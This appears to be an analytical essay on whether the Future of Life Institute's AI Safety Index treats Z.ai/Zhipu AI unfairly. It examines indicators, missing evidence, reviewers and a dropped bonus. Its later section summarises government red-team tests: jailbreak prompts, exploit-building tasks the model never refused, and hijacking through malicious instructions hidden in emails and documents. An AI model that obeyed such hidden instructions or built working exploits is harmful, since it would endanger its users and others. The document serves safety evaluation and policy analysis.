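The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself raises the main objection, which is that the index rewards published policies and promises, whereas a Chinese company mostly answers to its regulators, out of public view. FLI told the 2026 reviewers that these different contexts made a fair comparison "challenging", and that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them. A reviewer who looks only for published commitments could therefore wrongly conclude that a Chinese company takes less care over safety.

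Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, has described a similar system, though not in response to the index. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang, China's approach to frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. It does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

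That last detail weakens the objection, because if regulators don't ask for regular red-teaming, Z.ai's private dealings with them can't substitute for it. The reviewers made a similar point about existential safety when they called deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity". Regulators have few rules for systems that don't exist yet, so a developer that waits for instructions may have no plan when it needs one. Still, a company that obeys a competent regulator could be safer than one that makes its own promises and later drops them.

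Z.ai also chose to be judged by what it publishes when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. It promised then to publish a safety framework and hasn't done so. Its models also reach people whom Chinese regulators don't protect. Someone in Brazil can download GLM but can't read the security assessment that Z.ai filed in Beijing, so that person has to rely on published evidence.

FLI also marks down companies outside China for leaving safety to the regulator. Mistral, which is based in the EU, came last in July 2026 even though FLI calls the EU a leader in AI safety regulation. According to FLI, Z.ai gained more from Chinese rules than Mistral did from EU rules, since Z.ai's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment".

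The company survey only partly solves the problem of unpublished evidence. In 2026, 16 of its 35 questions were about whistleblowing, which gave Z.ai ample opportunity to describe arrangements it had never published. But FLI publishes the answers in full, so a company can't use the survey to share anything it must keep confidential.

### Which indicators depend on the country?

The table sorts the 37 indicators in the July 2026 index by how much they depend on where a company is based. Which indicators belong in the middle column is partly a matter of judgement.

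| Domain | Open to any company | Home country affects the evidence | Run by a bloc without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 7 | 2 (safety incidents, military use) | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 2 (company structure, whistleblowing record) | 0 |
| Information sharing | 6 | 2 (reporting incidents to governments, policy engagement) | 2 (G7 reporting, EU code) |
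| **Total** | **29** | **6** | **2** |

The two indicators in the last column are the clearest cases of a Western tilt. One tracks whether a company has reported on its safety and governance through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The other tracks whether it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code is open to Z.ai and to American companies, which are also foreign to the EU. But Z.ai has less reason than they do to report to the G7, which includes the United States but not China.

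These two indicators can't have lowered Z.ai's score much. If reviewers gave the ten indicators under information sharing equal weight, the two would make up one thirtieth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on both would raise Z.ai's score from 0.88 to about 1.01. Its grade would rise from a D- to a D, but it would stay in fifth place, behind Meta's 1.32. Even a B+ for the whole domain, the grade Anthropic received, would bring Z.ai only to about 1.26.

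The six indicators in the middle column do not all work against Chinese companies:

- **Safety incidents.** FLI counts publicly reported cases. American lawsuits leave a public record, such as the $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and a similar failure in China might leave much less of one. This probably favours Z.ai.
- **Military use.** FLI's evidence against Z.ai consists of US government allegations, which the company denies. A rival government isn't a neutral witness, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.
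- **Company structure.** FLI asks whether a company's legal setup puts safety ahead of profit, and the options depend on national law. Some US companies are public benefit corporations, which have a stated social purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The legal form doesn't guarantee a good grade, however. xAI had it in 2024 and scored 0.57 for governance, less than half of Zhipu AI's 1.18.
- **Whistleblowing record.** Retaliation may be harder to uncover in China, which would help Z.ai. But the reviewers did cite a case at Alibaba, so Chinese companies don't escape scrutiny altogether.
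- **Reporting incidents to governments.** Chinese law already requires some of this, which helps Z.ai.
- **Policy engagement.** FLI looks at public statements, consultations, testimony and coalitions. A Chinese company has fewer public occasions to argue for safety rules. It also has fewer occasions to lobby against them in public, which is what the reviewers held against OpenAI.

A few of the 29 indicators in the first column are also easier for American companies in practice. The US and British governments' AI institutes both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, and Z.ai might struggle to find foreign testers of that standing while it is on the US Entity List. Others are harder for any company that releases its model weights, because users can strip out the safeguards. That affects Mistral as well as Z.ai. (Endorsing FLI's own statement on superintelligence is a questionable thing to grade,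 but it is equally questionable for all nine companies.)

### Missing evidence

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no benchmark results for Zhipu AI from AIR-Bench, Scale's SEAL leaderboard or the Gray Swan arena. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The other two measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. FLI still listed among its key findings that "all the flagship models" were vulnerable to jailbreaks. That may well have been true of Zhipu's GLM-4, but FLI had no jailbreak results for that model.

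xAI lacked results from the same three sources, so the gap had little to do with being Chinese. Nor did it obviously hurt Zhipu AI, which scored 1.50 for current harms against xAI's 1.00. OpenAI had results from all four sources and scored only 1.68, and the reviewers criticised it for being especially easy to jailbreak. A company with no jailbreak results can't be criticised for bad ones.

The survey filled some gaps in Zhipu AI's favour. FLI's entries on Zhipu AI's carbon footprint, watermarks, user privacy and web crawling all came from the company's own unverified answers.

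FLI cited only one paper, in English, as Zhipu AI's safety research, which is a better example of possible unfairness. FLI relied on a survey of research at leading AI companies by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and a search of English papers could miss work published in Chinese. But research was only one of four indicators in the existential safety domain. If the reviewers had given Zhipu AI a D in that domain instead of zero, its total would have risen from 1.11 to about 1.28, and it would still have ranked fourth.

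In 2026, the Future of Life Institute again started from AILabWatch, an outside tracker of safety research, but this time it added papers from companies that the tracker doesn't cover.

Grading from a lack of evidence was still a problem in 2026, especially in governance. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. The scale has no mark for insufficient evidence, so readers can't tell whether a company has bad governance or governance that outsiders can't see.

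Independent research supports FLI's view that Chinese companies publish little. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for safety test results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

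The companies could have run more tests in private. The count also goes back to 2021, when published safety tests were rarer everywhere. China Economic Review gives no matching figure for American companies and no separate figure for Z.ai, which could be well above or below the average. Still, if SemiAnalysis found so little, FLI's sparse evidence probably isn't just due to a poor search.

### Who does the grading

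Nobody on the 2024 panel was based in China. Six of the seven reviewers worked at universities in the US or Canada, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, ran Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, invited all seven. The reviewers did give Zhipu AI some credit for complying with Chinese safety rules and sharing risk data with the authorities.

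Yi Zeng was on the panel by December 2025 and stayed on for the July 2026 edition. Zeng is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" and says it is trying to make the panel more geographically diverse.

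A single reviewer has limited influence on the score. If all seven reviewers graded every domain in July 2026, one reviewer giving Z.ai a full letter more in each would have raised its score by 0.14, to 1.02. If only three reviewers graded each domain, the same change would have raised it by 0.33, to 1.21. Either increase would have turned the D- into a D but left Z.ai behind Meta. FLI doesn't reveal which domains Zeng graded or what grades Zeng gave, so outsiders can't tell whether a Beijing-based reviewer judged Z.ai differently from the rest.

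### The bonus that FLI dropped

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned a bonus for Zhipu AI and xAI, but then dropped it. The bonus would have favoured Zhipu AI. FLI described its size in two ways, and the table shows the calculation for each.

| Company | Published score | With a third of a step | With a third of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu AI | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
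| xAI | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The larger bonus would have given Zhipu AI third place and a D+, but the smaller one, which FLI probably had in mind, would have left its grade at D.

Either way, the decision did not single out a Chinese company, because xAI lost the same bonus. The case for giving Zhipu a bonus has also weakened since, because its models have come close to the leaders', which leaves little reason to hold it to a lower standard. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

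### Do the scores show a regional bias?

The Future of Life Institute argues that poor safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". In July 2026 Z.ai scored 0.88, ahead of xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33). The three companies that failed were xAI from the US, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the institute placed two American and three Chinese companies together in a lower tier, far behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

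This shows that the reviewers are willing to fail Western companies, but it doesn't prove that they hold Chinese ones to the same standard. In July 2026 the five American-owned companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74. The gap doesn't prove bias either, since the three highest-scoring companies publish far more about their safety work than the others.

A better test is to compare companies in the same position, such as the four of the nine that had no published safety framework in July 2026. Of these, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. xAI had published a framework but got only a D. This suggests the reviewers were, if anything, slightly more lenient with two of the Chinese companies than with Mistral, the European one. However, this is just one domain, and no other allows such a simple comparison.

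### What other testers found

Results from outside the index offer another check, although few are about Z.ai in particular. In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 models, four of which were GLM models. According to ChinAI, one model was rated "controllable" risk, the safest level, while three were rated low risk, nine medium and two high. These totals don't show which ratings the GLM models received, so they could have been the four safest or included both of the riskiest. CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests in June and July 2026 and said it would publicise the results.

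CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 are far more informative. They cover three kinds of misuse:

- **Cyberattacks.** CAISI made 30 openly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI set it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused.
- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail.
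- **Hijacking.** CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that the model was handling. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. Attacks that CAISI developed specifically for each model took more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

CAISI is hardly a disinterested judge, since it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which put Z.ai on the Entity List. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own service, but tested the American models with all the safeguards their public users get. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might have come out differently. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to Z.ai's chatbot, but it is, if anything, generous as a measure of what people can do with the downloaded model,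 because CAISI left the model's built-in safeguards in place and a determined user can remove them.

For current harms, the July 2026 reviewers put Z.ai above DeepSeek and below Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI's biology and hijacking results similarly put GLM-5.2 between other Chinese models and American ones. The reviewers could not have copied these results, because FLI stopped collecting evidence before GLM-5.2 came out. They graded its predecessor, GLM-5, so the match is only approximate. Still, it gives no sign that they underrated Z.ai's safeguards because the company is Chinese.
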